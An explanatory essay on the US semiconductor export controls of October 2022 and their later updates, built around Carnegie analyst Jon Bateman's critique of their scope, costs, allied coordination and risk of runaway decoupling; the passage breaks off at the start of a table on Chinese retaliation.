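# Jon Bateman on US semiconductor export controls against China

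## What did the October 2022 chip controls do, and who is Jon Bateman?

Jon Bateman is an American policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and previously worked at the Pentagon. He is a prominent critic of the restrictions that the Biden administration placed on China's access to advanced computer chips on 7 October 2022. Bateman accepts that the United States needs some limits on the technology it shares with China, but he argues that these restrictions went well beyond the security reasons the government gave for them.

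The restrictions are export controls, which forbid anyone to sell or transfer a listed item abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence.

### Chips and the firms that make them

A chip is a piece of silicon carrying microscopic switches called transistors. An advanced chip has tens of billions of them. Logic chips do calculations, DRAM chips hold data while a computer is working on it, and NAND chips store data for the long term. Engineers name each generation of manufacturing after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). A lower number means smaller transistors, which switch faster and use less power.

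Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers through multiplications and additions, most of which can run at the same time. Graphics processors and similar chips suit this work because they do thousands of calculations at once. One chip is not nearly enough, so developers connect thousands of them in a data centre. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and a slow connection leaves fast processors idle. Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, therefore depends on both how quickly each chip calculates and how quickly data moves between chips.

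Very few firms can make any of this. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the leading AI chips. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the controls that former Pentagon AI official Gregory Allen wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes a brokerage estimate that Nvidia alone had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. Chip designers use software from three companies based in the United States, one of which has a German parent. They send their designs to a factory, usually one owned by TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea. SK Hynix, also South Korean, is a major maker of memory chips.

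The factories in turn depend on machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, lay down films of metal, etch material away and inspect the result. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced printing machines. American and Japanese firms supply much of the rest, and their technicians often work inside the factories to keep the machines running. According to CSIS, no advanced chip factory could operate without American technology.

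Washington set out to use that dependence. A Chinese company could in principle build the whole chain at home, but a Boston Consulting Group estimate, cited in CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, found that a self-sufficient chip supply chain would cost any country $1 trillion.

### The rules of 7 October 2022

At the start of September 2022, it became public that the Commerce Department had sent Nvidia and AMD letters restricting sales of their best AI chips to China. The full rule followed five weeks later. Its limits on equipment took effect immediately, those on American personnel on 12 October, and those on chips and supercomputers on 21 October.

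The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), by citing China's use of advanced computing in nuclear and hypersonic weapons design, military decision-making and mass surveillance. But the rule applied to every buyer in China, civilian or military. CSIS attributed this breadth to the failure of a narrower restriction. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies.

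An exporter needed a licence for any chip that met both of two conditions. First, the chip could move 600 gigabytes or more per second to and from other chips, not counting ordinary working memory. Second, it had a processing score of 4,800 or more. BIS calculated this score by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers the chip was handling.

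The rule multiplied operations per second by the bit length of the numbers because chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a plain count of operations would depend on which length the manufacturer advertised. A chip doing 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scored 4,800, as did one doing 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The condition on links exempted powerful chips meant to work alone, such as those in video game consoles, but covered the ones that data centres connect in large numbers. Computers containing a controlled chip also needed a licence. BIS expected the new chip and computer controls to bring in 1,600 extra licence applications a year.

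A separate provision covered parts for any Chinese supercomputer, which BIS defined as a system with at least 100 petaflops of total computing power (100 million billion operations a second) at 64-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet. It applied even to components below the chip threshold, if the seller knew they were going into such a system.

BIS added a list of chipmaking deposition machines to its controls that apply to all of China. The entries are very specific. One covers machines that can fill a microscopic gap with tungsten or cobalt and leave no hole wider than 3 nanometres.

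The broader limit depended on what a factory made. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set out, it applied to plants in China producing any of these:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with the raised, three-dimensional transistors used at that scale
- DRAM at 18 nanometres or less
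- NAND with 128 or more layers of memory cells

Sellers needed a licence to supply any item under US export jurisdiction, including older tools and spare parts, if they knew it was for chipmaking at such a plant. SMIC, China's most advanced logic manufacturer, had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel. CSIS read the rule as an attempt to shut down that production line. Another provision restricted parts for Chinese companies trying to build their own chipmaking machines.

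American citizens, permanent residents and companies needed a licence to help develop or make chips at the restricted plants, even when the goods involved contained nothing American. Servicing a machine or arranging a shipment counted as help. This requirement had the quickest effect of any part of the controls. ASML reportedly told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule, and, according to CSIS, at least 43 senior executives of Chinese chip firms had to choose between their jobs and their US citizenship.

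Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan and South Korea, so a ban on shipments from the United States alone would have missed them. BIS therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. If a Chinese company designs an AI chip above the threshold and asks TSMC to make it, the chip counts as a product of American technology because TSMC's factory contains American machines. Since TSMC also knows the chip is going to China, it needs a US licence, even though no part of the transaction takes place in the United States.

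BIS wrote one such rule for advanced chips and another for supercomputers, and it widened an existing rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. These included the National University of Defense Technology, several national supercomputing centres and the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii.

BIS would review licence applications for most of these transactions under a "presumption of denial", meaning that applicants should expect a refusal. CSIS said the licence requirement was in practice a ban. The main exception was for chip factories in China owned by companies from the United States or friendly countries, where BIS would decide case by case. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix soon obtained one-year permissions for their Chinese plants. A temporary general licence, valid until April 2023, also let some companies continue to have chips assembled and tested in China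 for customers elsewhere.

No ally had agreed to match the rules when they came out. US officials conceded at the time that the rules would become less effective if other countries didn't join, because Dutch or Japanese suppliers could replace some of the lost US supply.

### The A100, the A800 and the 2023 update

Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for AI data centres in 2022, met both conditions and so needed a licence. Nvidia rates it at 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplied by 8, that comes to 4,992, just above the 4,800 threshold. Its link runs at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the rule's minimum.

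Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese buyers. It had the same processing score, 4,992, but its link speed was under 600, and the rule restricted only chips that met both conditions. Henshall (2023) reported in *What to Know About U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports to China*, for *Time*, that Nvidia did the same with its next generation, selling the H800 in place of the H100. All of this was legal. BIS later concluded that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the originals, which suggests that it had put too much weight on link speed when it wrote the rule.

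On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition. A chip designed or marketed for data centres now needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more on processing alone, so the A800, which scored 4,992, needed one. To prevent buyers from using a larger number of weaker chips instead, BIS also added a second test. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a data-centre chip scoring as little as 1,600 needed a licence if its performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92.

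Density is a rough measure of how modern a chip is. A data-centre chip that scores 2,000 and measures 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7 and needs a licence. An older design that takes up 800 square millimetres to reach the same score has a density of 2.5, and the exporter can ship it freely. Exporters had to notify BIS before sending China chips just below the main thresholds or the most powerful gaming chips, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090.

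The update also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, to make resale to China harder, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever their data centres were. An Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia could expect to be refused H100s, while a French company's subsidiary there could expect approval. Chinese firms could still rent the same chips from foreign cloud companies. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, told Henshall that the new limits on chips were much tighter but that the equipment rules might still have loopholes.

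On 2 December 2024, BIS expanded the controls again to cover high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. It also introduced new foreign direct product rules and added more names to the Entity List (Welch and Schneider, 2024, *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*). In January 2025, before Joe Biden left office, BIS tightened the checks that chip factories must make on their customers and published an "AI diffusion" rule that would have required licences for advanced chips in most of the world. The Trump administration abandoned the diffusion rule that May, before companies had to comply with it.

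### Bateman's career and writings

Bateman began his career at the Defense Intelligence Agency, where he led teams that assessed Iran's leadership, internal stability and cyber activities. He then became a director for cyber strategy in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and later joined the staff of General Joseph Dunford, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer. According to his Carnegie Endowment staff biography, *Jon Bateman*, he was the chairman's first civilian speechwriter and the lead analyst in his internal think tank. He has a law degree from Harvard. He now co-directs Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs Program, which works on AI, cybersecurity, biotechnology and the information environment, and hosts the podcast *The World Unpacked*. Little of this work is specifically about semiconductors. He came to the chip controls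 as a strategist, and he writes mostly about their aims, costs and risks.

The earliest of Bateman's three most relevant works is *On Decoupling*, a short commentary of 9 September 2020 about technological decoupling, the reduction of technology ties between the United States and China. Bateman thought the word misleading because it suggests unplugging a cable, when the two countries' technologies are intertwined across the world economy. He complained that American leaders were cutting ties without having decided whether they wanted to make the United States safer and richer or to contain China's rise. As an example, he wrote that cutting off Huawei's chip supply would also weaken the American semiconductor industry.

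On 25 April 2022 Bateman published a long report, *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, with a foreword by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. It sorts the American debate into camps and proposes narrow restrictions on China alongside heavy investment at home. The report came out more than five months before the chip controls, so it shows what Bateman wanted before he knew what the government would do.

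The third is his response to the controls, an October 2022 article in *Foreign Policy* titled "Biden Is Now All-In on Taking Out China" online. His analysis was out within a week of the rule. Collier (2022), in *Xi Jinping's tough choices in the chip wars*, a note for investors dated 14 October, compared it with Gregory Allen's and remarked that two former Defense Department analysts with similar backgrounds had reached opposite views of the same policy.

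## What did Bateman think the controls were for?

Bateman complained in October 2022 that the controls were aimed at China's technological rise in general, and that the military reasons for them were too minor to explain the damage the controls would do. His April 2022 report describes what he would have accepted.

### Three camps

Bateman divided the American debate over technological decoupling into three camps, a division he admitted was crude. Restrictionists see technology ties as a contest in which China gains lasting advantages and Americans get little more than cheaper goods. This camp includes China hawks, many national security officials and some human rights advocates. Senator Tom Cotton, for example, had proposed sweeping export controls on high-end chips. Cooperationists think the ties mostly benefit the United States. They include many businesses, some progressives and the activists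 who want a single open internet.

Centrists, including Bateman, want a few carefully drawn restrictions, preferably agreed with allies, and large investments at home. Their slogan is "small yard, high fence", meaning strong protection for a few sensitive technologies. In early 2022 Bateman placed official Washington's opinion somewhere between the centrists and the restrictionists.

Bateman favored the centrist course because nobody could yet know how China's intentions would change or how AI would affect economies and armies, and he wanted to keep American options open. He thought that what he called offensive measures, such as spending on research and education, would help the US whether the two countries ended up separating or trading, but these take years to work. Defensive measures, meaning restrictions on China, work quickly, so he wanted to use them while the investments took effect.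 He would impose new restrictions only where China seemed close to an advantage that was unique, important and long-lasting.

His best example was 5G mobile network equipment. Until 2019, the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE looked likely to dominate the world market. Countries keep their networks for many years, so competitors who arrived late would have found few customers. American restrictions and diplomacy slowed both companies. Bateman thought few other technologies would offer such a clear case.

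### A test for military controls

Bateman counted nine purposes behind American technology restrictions, from preventing espionage to winning votes at home. The most important one for chips is keeping a military edge over China. He thought the Pentagon's talk of a "competitive edge" was too vague to guide anyone, because nearly all technology has some military use. He proposed a narrower goal of slowing China's acquisition of technologies that could thwart US defence planning.

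Under Bateman's proposal, the Pentagon would begin with its classified planning scenarios, such as helping to defend Taiwan, and ask which new Chinese capability would most increase the chance of an American failure. Bateman thought the Pentagon could answer fairly concretely for the next five or ten years. Capabilities further off would need a stronger case. Intelligence analysts would then judge whether China's armed forces could obtain the technology, use it well, and do so without foreign help. Regulators would ask whether a control could work, and the National Security Council would lead a review of the economic and diplomatic side effects.

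Swarms of cheap, self-coordinating drones might pass the first part of this test, since they could overwhelm an aircraft carrier. But China makes most of its own drones, so American controls might achieve little except against a few specialised parts. "AI" failed because the category was too broad for anyone to control or to assess for its military effect.

Bateman named semiconductors and 5G equipment as areas where controls were "clearly desirable". He supported the Trump administration's pressure on the Netherlands to withhold ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which would have helped China make chips at 5 and 7 nanometres. He also wanted American companies to keep selling ordinary chips to China, because the revenue paid for research. Most experts thought China was still about a decade behind in key parts of chip design and manufacturing, so he saw no need for a wider ban.

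Bateman was already worried about US policy on Chinese supercomputing. For decades the US government had let American companies sell supercomputers to China for civilian use. After 2015 it put nearly every major Chinese supercomputing organisation on the Entity List, including ones that also do weather forecasting and biomedical research. Bateman pointed out that the United States had gone from opposing military use of supercomputers to opposing Chinese supercomputing as a whole, and that no official had publicly discussed the change. He asked the Biden administration to review its semiconductor restrictions for effects beyond the military, but in October it extended them to the entire country.

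### The argument of October 2022

Bateman's response in *Foreign Policy*, "Biden Is Now All-In on Taking Out China", soon reached readers well outside the Washington debate. Geopolitical Economy Report, an outlet hostile to American foreign policy, quoted him at length in *US waging ‘unilateral’ economic and tech war to halt China’s rise*, presenting him as an insider making an admission. But Bateman was arguing with American hawks, and he wanted some restrictions himself.

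In passages that Geopolitical Economy Report reproduced, Bateman wrote that the controls showed, more than any earlier American action, a "single-minded focus" on thwarting Chinese capabilities at a fundamental level. He argued that although the government called them a security measure, most of the damage to China would be economic and "well out of proportion" to the military and intelligence concerns that officials had cited. He took the administration's brief consultation with allies and companies as proof that it cared more about hobbling China than about the diplomatic and economic consequences.

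He concluded from this that the restrictionists "have won the strategy debate inside the Biden administration" against the centrists. He thought Biden had been more systematic than Donald Trump, whose erratic statements left companies and foreign governments uncertain. He called the new policy "quasi-containment" and expected the mindset behind it to lead to much broader decoupling.

This is hard to reconcile with a passage in Bateman's April report where he advised the government to justify new technology controls on national security grounds, even when the original motive was economic competition, and to keep secret its method for choosing economically strategic technologies. Otherwise, he warned, China would accuse the United States of attacking world trade rules. Having recommended this himself, he can't really object that officials gave a security justification for a measure with economic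 effects. His stronger complaint is about the scope of the controls. In the same chapter, he counts semiconductors among the strategic industries but asks for controls on them to be "carefully targeted".

### The case for the controls

Three weeks before the rules came out, Biden's national security adviser described the thinking behind them at a technology conference. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, where the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He argued that computing drives scientific discovery, economic growth and the modernisation of armed forces.

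According to a speaker in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, neither Congress nor the Trump or Biden administration had spelled out what national security meant for China policy beyond traditional military concerns until Sullivan did so in his speech. A later analysis in Foreign Policy (2023) treated the October controls as Sullivan's principle put into practice.

Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest possible lead supports Bateman's reading more directly than any estimate of economic damage, because it gives officials no point at which to stop, as a policy of staying two generations ahead would. But much of the speech could have come from a centrist. Sullivan listed investment and talent ahead of protecting technology, pointed to the $52 billion that the CHIPS Act provided for American chipmaking and research, and promised to tailor restrictions to security concerns. The administration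 was doing the domestic half of what Bateman had recommended, but it disagreed with him about how far the restrictions should go.

Gregory Allen gave the fullest defence of that reach in his CSIS analysis. When only the letters to Nvidia and AMD were public, critics said the policy would help Chinese chip designers. These designers couldn't match Nvidia without more customers, and they couldn't win customers without matching Nvidia. Programmers also depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running many calculations at once, and switching to another chip meant solving hard problems that CUDA had already solved. A ban would force Chinese customers to switch anyway and give the local designers the customers they needed.

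Allen agreed that a ban on chips alone would make no sense. He argued that the October rules closed the ways around one. A Chinese company that wanted to design its own AI chips would need American design software. If it used a pirated copy, it would still need a factory, and the foreign direct product rule had closed advanced factories abroad to it. A factory in China would need American machines, and Chinese engineers who tried to build those machines themselves would need American components. By this reasoning, the rules had to reach far into Chinese industry because narrower ones would have sped up the growth of Chinese competitors.

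The rules covered civilian buyers because of military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of making the best commercial technology available to its armed forces. Shell companies had already got around the narrower Intel ban, so Allen concluded that the United States could enforce a ban on military use only by ending all sales of these chips to China. Bateman had written in April that seamless fusion was still more aspiration than reality, but he accepted that Beijing could compel companies to help with important military programmes.

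Allen described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill", which is harsher than anything in the quoted parts of Bateman's article. But he denied that the government was trying to push China into a recession, as it had with that year's controls on Russia. Even so, his list of the Chinese actions that had exhausted American patience includes market access restrictions, forced technology transfer and the suppression of democracy in Hong Kong, none of which is a military threat.

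Officials mostly gave military reasons for the controls. Several former officials called Tarun Chhabra, who now leads national security policy at the AI company Anthropic, central to the chip strategy. In *Wired*'s *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, he says American technology should not help adversaries build AI to use against American troops and infrastructure. The administration also insisted, according to the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*, that it wanted to limit only China's ability to make cutting-edge chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes in its study of Biden's China policy that the White House tried to combine vigorous competition, including in technology, with restraint, under the motto "Competition, not conflict".

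Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, recalls in the same *Wired* article that the White House pushed to restrict more items while the Commerce Department wanted a more tailored approach. His superior, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, said near the end of Biden's term that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that export controls were only speed bumps. Bateman was therefore right that the administration was divided, but the side he thought had lost still ran the department that wrote the rules. Even so, the hawks had the upper hand for most of the following years, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

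### Sheehan's bet

Matt Sheehan, a colleague of Bateman's at Carnegie, also thought that the government was trying to undermine China's technological capabilities, but he was more interested in whether it could succeed. *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan 2022), published three weeks after the rules, describes a trade-off that American policymakers had argued about for years. Selling China good chips strengthens it today but keeps it dependent, which gives the United States leverage later. Cutting off the chips hurts China immediately but gives its companies a reason to work with one another.

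That cooperation matters because chip companies improve by solving problems together. A toolmaker learns from the factory that uses its machines, and a factory learns from demanding designers. As long as China's best designers could send their work to TSMC, they had little reason to work with a weaker factory at home. Chinese factories likewise preferred foreign machines, so Chinese toolmakers had trouble getting started.

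The administration also cut off machine components and American expertise, betting that this would slow Chinese companies more than their new cooperation would help them. Sheehan expected devastating effects for one to three years. In years four to ten, he thought China would probably find other suppliers, mainly because foreign companies would redesign their products without American parts to avoid American rules. The US share of the satellite export market had similarly fallen from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent a decade later, after the United States restricted those exports. Beyond ten years, he considered the outcome deeply uncertain. China's chip industry might fail to recover, or it might emerge strong and free of American control.

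Sheehan had warned against this strategy before the government adopted it, but his account offers a reason for the breadth of the rules other than a desire to harm China's economy. It also shows another disagreement between Bateman and the administration. Bateman wanted to keep American options open until the future became clearer, whereas the administration used its leverage while it still had it, though some would be hard to regain if the strategy failed.

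### Can a chip control spare civilians?

Bateman infers motive from economic damage, but that damage is poor evidence of motive when a technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Suppose the Chinese armed forces use 5 of every 100 advanced AI chips sold to China, and the sellers can't tell which 5. Blocking those 5 requires blocking all 100, so civilians suffer 95 percent of the loss. A government that cared only about China's military would therefore do as much economic damage as one that wanted to weaken China's economy.

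Withholding ASML's best machines, the restriction that Bateman praised, also hurts Chinese civilians far more than soldiers, because phone and computer makers are among the biggest users of chips at 5 and 7 nanometres. So he can't have thought that mostly civilian damage was enough to condemn a control. His objection must have been that the military benefit of the October rules was too small to justify the harm. That judgement depends heavily on how much AI will matter in war, and Bateman doubted that AI would be decisive soon.

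A government can still spare part of the economy by restricting certain products instead of certain customers, and the October rules did this to some extent. Chinese companies could keep buying ordinary chips and game console processors, and factories making older kinds of chip could still buy many American machines. This counts against the idea that officials mainly wanted to damage China's economy as a whole, because the obvious target would then have been ordinary chips, which cars and household appliances need.

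Other choices fit Bateman's view better. The government targeted factories that were already running. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described the main goal of the equipment rules as holding Chinese logic chips short of the 16 and 14 nanometre generation, which SMIC had already reached. The restrictions on storage chips are even harder to explain by concerns about weapons design or AI. They affected YMTC, a Chinese memory company that Apple had been considering as a supplier for iPhones sold in China. Sullivan had also praised the controls on Russia because they showed that export restrictions could "impose costs on adversaries" as well as keep technology away from them.

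This evidence supports a more limited version of Bateman's claim. Officials set out to hold back China's advanced chip industry as a whole, and Sullivan came close to saying so. They seem to have done it largely for military reasons and accepted the economic damage as a consequence. The Quincy Institute's *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations* argues that, whatever the US motive, these industries matter so much that shutting China out of them threatens Chinese leaders' core concerns about growth, security and their own legitimacy, even though American leaders may regard the measures as prudent.

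Bateman's objection to an open-ended goal is sound whatever the motive was. His test required the Pentagon to name a particular Chinese capability and period. In its published reasons for the October rules, BIS listed broad uses such as weapons design and military decision-making. Officials may have done the more exact analysis in secret, since the planning scenarios are classified, but companies and foreign governments had no way to tell where the restrictions would end. After leaving office, Sullivan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that to prevail in its technology rivalry with China, Washington "needs a clear definition of success".

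## What costs and escalation did Bateman warn of, and did they come?

Most of Bateman's case against broad restrictions concerned damage to the United States. He warned that American companies would lose money they needed for research, allies would resent American pressure, and other governments and companies would cut ties faster than Washington wanted. Most of the evidence on how these warnings turned out comes from other analysts, mainly at CSIS.

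### Lost sales and research

Chip companies pay for new products out of current sales. If a toolmaker spends 15 percent of its revenue on research, losing $1 billion of Chinese orders takes $150 million out of its research budget, unless it finds other buyers or accepts lower profits. A foreign competitor that picks up the orders also gains revenue to fund its own research.

Bateman raised this problem in 2020, when the Trump administration was trying to cut off Huawei's chips. In "On Decoupling", he also described a dilemma he didn't claim to solve. Sweeping controls could slow American innovation or even end economic ties with China, but narrow ones might let through technology with military uses. In a January 2023 NPR interview, published by WFAE as *The U.S. seeks to cut off China from Dutch semiconductors*, he applied the warning about innovation to the new chip controls, saying they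 could make it harder for American companies to get the funds and talent they needed to stay ahead.

His April 2022 report describes a less obvious cost. Officials like to keep their options open by writing broad rules and deciding individual cases in secret, so companies and universities that can't tell what is allowed also avoid a lot of harmless activity. Bateman gave the example of six Chinese researchers whom the Justice Department charged in July 2020 with hiding links to China's armed forces. More than a thousand others reportedly left the United States afterwards, which surprised American officials. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against five of the six. ASML reacted similarly in October 2022 when it ordered its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers.

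However, the three largest American makers of chipmaking equipment, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, increased their sales in China faster than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. ASML and the Japanese companies Tokyo Electron and Advantest also did better in China than elsewhere. These findings come from CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which collected the Chinese revenue of the world's six largest equipment makers from their financial reports. Its author, Gregory Allen, had defended the controls in 2022.

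Allen's explanation is that Chinese factories were stockpiling. American officials had said they would update the controls every year, so buyers ordered machines before the next update could stop them. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, told investors that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less because they were still trying to "digest" what they had. Some of these sales therefore replaced later ones, and figures that stop in 2024 can't show how large the eventual loss will be.

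CSIS also argues that much of the demand will move elsewhere. If a Chinese factory can't make an advanced chip, a factory in Taiwan or the United States will make it instead and need similar machines. ASML's finance chief said that the company forecasts worldwide demand for silicon wafers and that where they are made doesn't matter. This argument is convincing for ASML, which has no competitor for its best machines, but less reassuring for an American company whose Chinese customers can turn to a local supplier.

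An earlier CSIS study, *Balancing the Ledger*, was closer to Bateman's view. It called the effect on some American equipment companies' revenue significant and warned that their research could suffer. Both findings could be true if companies lost orders for advanced tools but sold even more of the older ones. Nvidia, a chip designer, took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 after Washington restricted its H20 chip for China, although demand elsewhere kept its total revenue rising.

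Company revenue also doesn't show a loss to American manufacturing. CSIS compared the three American toolmakers' sales in China with the value of all chipmaking machinery shipped there from the United States. Sales were 1.1 times shipments in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024, because the companies increasingly supplied China from factories abroad. Many earlier controls applied only to goods leaving the United States. KLA's chief executive told investors in 2020 that a new rule would affect tools made in California, but the company also had plants in Israel and Singapore. KLA and Applied Materials have since committed to large expansions in Singapore, and Lam has built its biggest factory in Malaysia.

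### Did the controls make China self-sufficient?

The other half of the cost argument is that a ban undermines itself by giving Chinese toolmakers customers they would never have won from American competitors. The counterargument is that Beijing had already decided to replace foreign suppliers. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. A 2015 plan set targets for equipment, including that Chinese suppliers provide 30 percent of tools for the 20 to 14 nanometre generations by 2025. Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the October 2022 controls.

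Chinese toolmakers remained small at first. CSIS calculated that they supplied 9.6 percent of the equipment bought in China in 2023 and 3.2 percent worldwide, though the research firm Bernstein estimated their share of the Chinese market at about 15 percent. Nearly all of their equipment was for older kinds of chips. Their research spending grew very quickly from 2015, though slightly more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate solar panels without American export controls to prompt it.

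But the controls did make Chinese leaders and companies more determined. In April 2018 the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American chips, and in later speeches Xi Jinping and other leaders treated this as proof that China needed to rely on itself. Allen accepts this but argues that wanting better machines doesn't give China the ability to build them. The October 2022 rules took away the American components and engineers that Chinese toolmakers had been using.

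He illustrates the point with nuclear submarines. Selling them to China would fund American research and reduce China's need for its own designs. Yet nobody thinks the United States would gain, because China would copy the submarines and keep supporting its own shipyards. The example shows that extra research money can't justify every sale, but it is much weaker against Bateman, who supported withholding ASML's best machines and wanted sales of ordinary chips to continue. The military danger is reason enough not to sell submarines, but the two men disagree about how large that danger is for most chips.

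The 2023 market shares are also too early to test Sheehan's forecast that China would probably find other suppliers in years four to ten. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a February 2026 analysis in the journal *American Affairs* that found China's equipment industry had matured to a degree that would have seemed implausible a few years earlier. The analysis also reported that Huawei was building factories in Shenzhen for commercial production at 7 nanometres. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, comes close to Bateman's original position. He concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and recommends targeted restrictions alongside steady investment at home.

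### The Netherlands and Japan

A control that the United States imposes alone may just shift sales to foreign competitors. The foreign direct product rule reduces this risk, but it applies to foreign companies whether or not their governments agree.

Bateman had criticised this way of dealing with allies in 2020, when he wrote that the Trump administration had "bullied" its closest democratic allies with only modest success. He didn't think cooperation would be easy either, since some partners were unwilling to break with China. In October 2022 he complained that the Biden administration had consulted allies only briefly. When the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited the White House in January 2023, Bateman told NPR that the United States could alienate countries like the Netherlands with restrictions that hurt friendly foreign companies as much as American ones.

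Ruwitch (2023) reported for NPR on the same day that the administration denied pushing anyone. But it needed Dutch and Japanese help. Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford, told Ruwitch that if those countries kept selling, China could build a supply chain independent of the United States. Xi had already lobbied Rutte in person in November. Rhodium Group's *Running Target*, an analysis of the 2022 turn in American policy, mentions growing American frustration over whether key allies were ready to restrict exports. This suggests that the administration acted alone partly because persuading allies had been slow.

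Within two weeks of Bateman's interview, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict equipment sales. The governments kept the terms secret, probably to make Chinese retaliation less likely, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. The paper also credits the Biden administration with taking its allies' concerns seriously. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. In September the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, which are a generation behind the extreme ultraviolet machines it was already withholding from China.

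Bateman was therefore too pessimistic about whether allies would go along. Acting first may even have helped, because Washington could show that its own companies were already giving up sales. But Chinese chipmakers had almost a year to buy Dutch and Japanese machines before those countries' rules took effect, and CSIS says they went on a "shopping spree". In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC had reportedly made using ASML's deep ultraviolet machines and American tools. A joint rule from the start would have closed the gap between the American and allied controls, though Chinese chipmakers could also have stockpiled machines while the three governments negotiated it.

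The allies' rules were also narrower. CSIS notes that Japan had no equivalent of the Entity List, that neither country named China as a country of concern, and that American allies hadn't copied the reach of US rules over goods made abroad. A Japanese or European company could therefore keep trading with China through an overseas subsidiary.

The US government continued to press for more restrictions, and by April 2024 it wanted the Dutch to stop repairing advanced machines they had already sold to China, according to *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* (Lim, 2024). The Dutch government extended its licensing to two older ASML models that September and to more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. When BIS widened its equipment controls in December 2024, it exempted companies in Japan and the Netherlands from the new foreign direct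 product rules and left the restrictions to their governments.

The three countries' rules have moved closer on the most advanced machines but still don't match. Chen and Tozzi (2026) were still arguing in July 2026, in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, that the United States must rally its partners to keep such equipment from China. More than three years after the deal, Washington has kept its allies' cooperation but not gotten the common policy that Bateman thought should come first.

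### Runaway decoupling

Bateman's third warning was that the United States would lose control over the pace of technological decoupling. He thought it had set that pace since the mid-2010s, while Beijing and most companies reacted cautiously, but he expected each new American restriction to give others a reason to act before the next one.

Suppose a company is designing a machine that it will sell for ten years. An American part may be legal today, but if the US government bans it in year three, the company will have to redesign the machine. So it chooses another supplier at the start, and the American company loses ten years of sales that no rule had forbidden.

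Governments can set off a similar process by retaliating. In 2020 the Trump administration, citing data security, ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok. Less than a year later Beijing gave the same reason when it pressed the ride-hailing company DiDi to leave the New York Stock Exchange. Several American senators then used DiDi's case to argue for removing Chinese companies from American exchanges sooner. Bateman thought American politics also favored more restrictions, because politicians find restrictions on China easy to impose and hard to lift, and Congress tends to turn temporary ones into law. He advised the government to keep its restrictions precise and explain its aims publicly, so that companies and foreign governments would have less reason to guess.

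Companies did act early. YMTC, the Chinese memory maker, began removing American technology from its production in 2019, when, as CSIS points out, no significant American export controls applied to it. The project occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. More recently, Chinese customers have told foreign toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of their supply chains. One Japanese executive planned separate supply chains for the American and Chinese blocs, the costly duplication Bateman had predicted on NPR.

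Fear of future rules led YMTC to drop American suppliers, but it led other Chinese companies to stockpile as many American machines as they could, so trade grew at first. Bateman had expected companies to respond to uncertainty mainly by cutting ties.

### Retaliation and truces

Bateman had also listed ways Beijing might retaliate, including two it later used. China banned purchases of certain American products and restricted rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, whose supply it nearly monopolises.

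| Date | China's measure | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|
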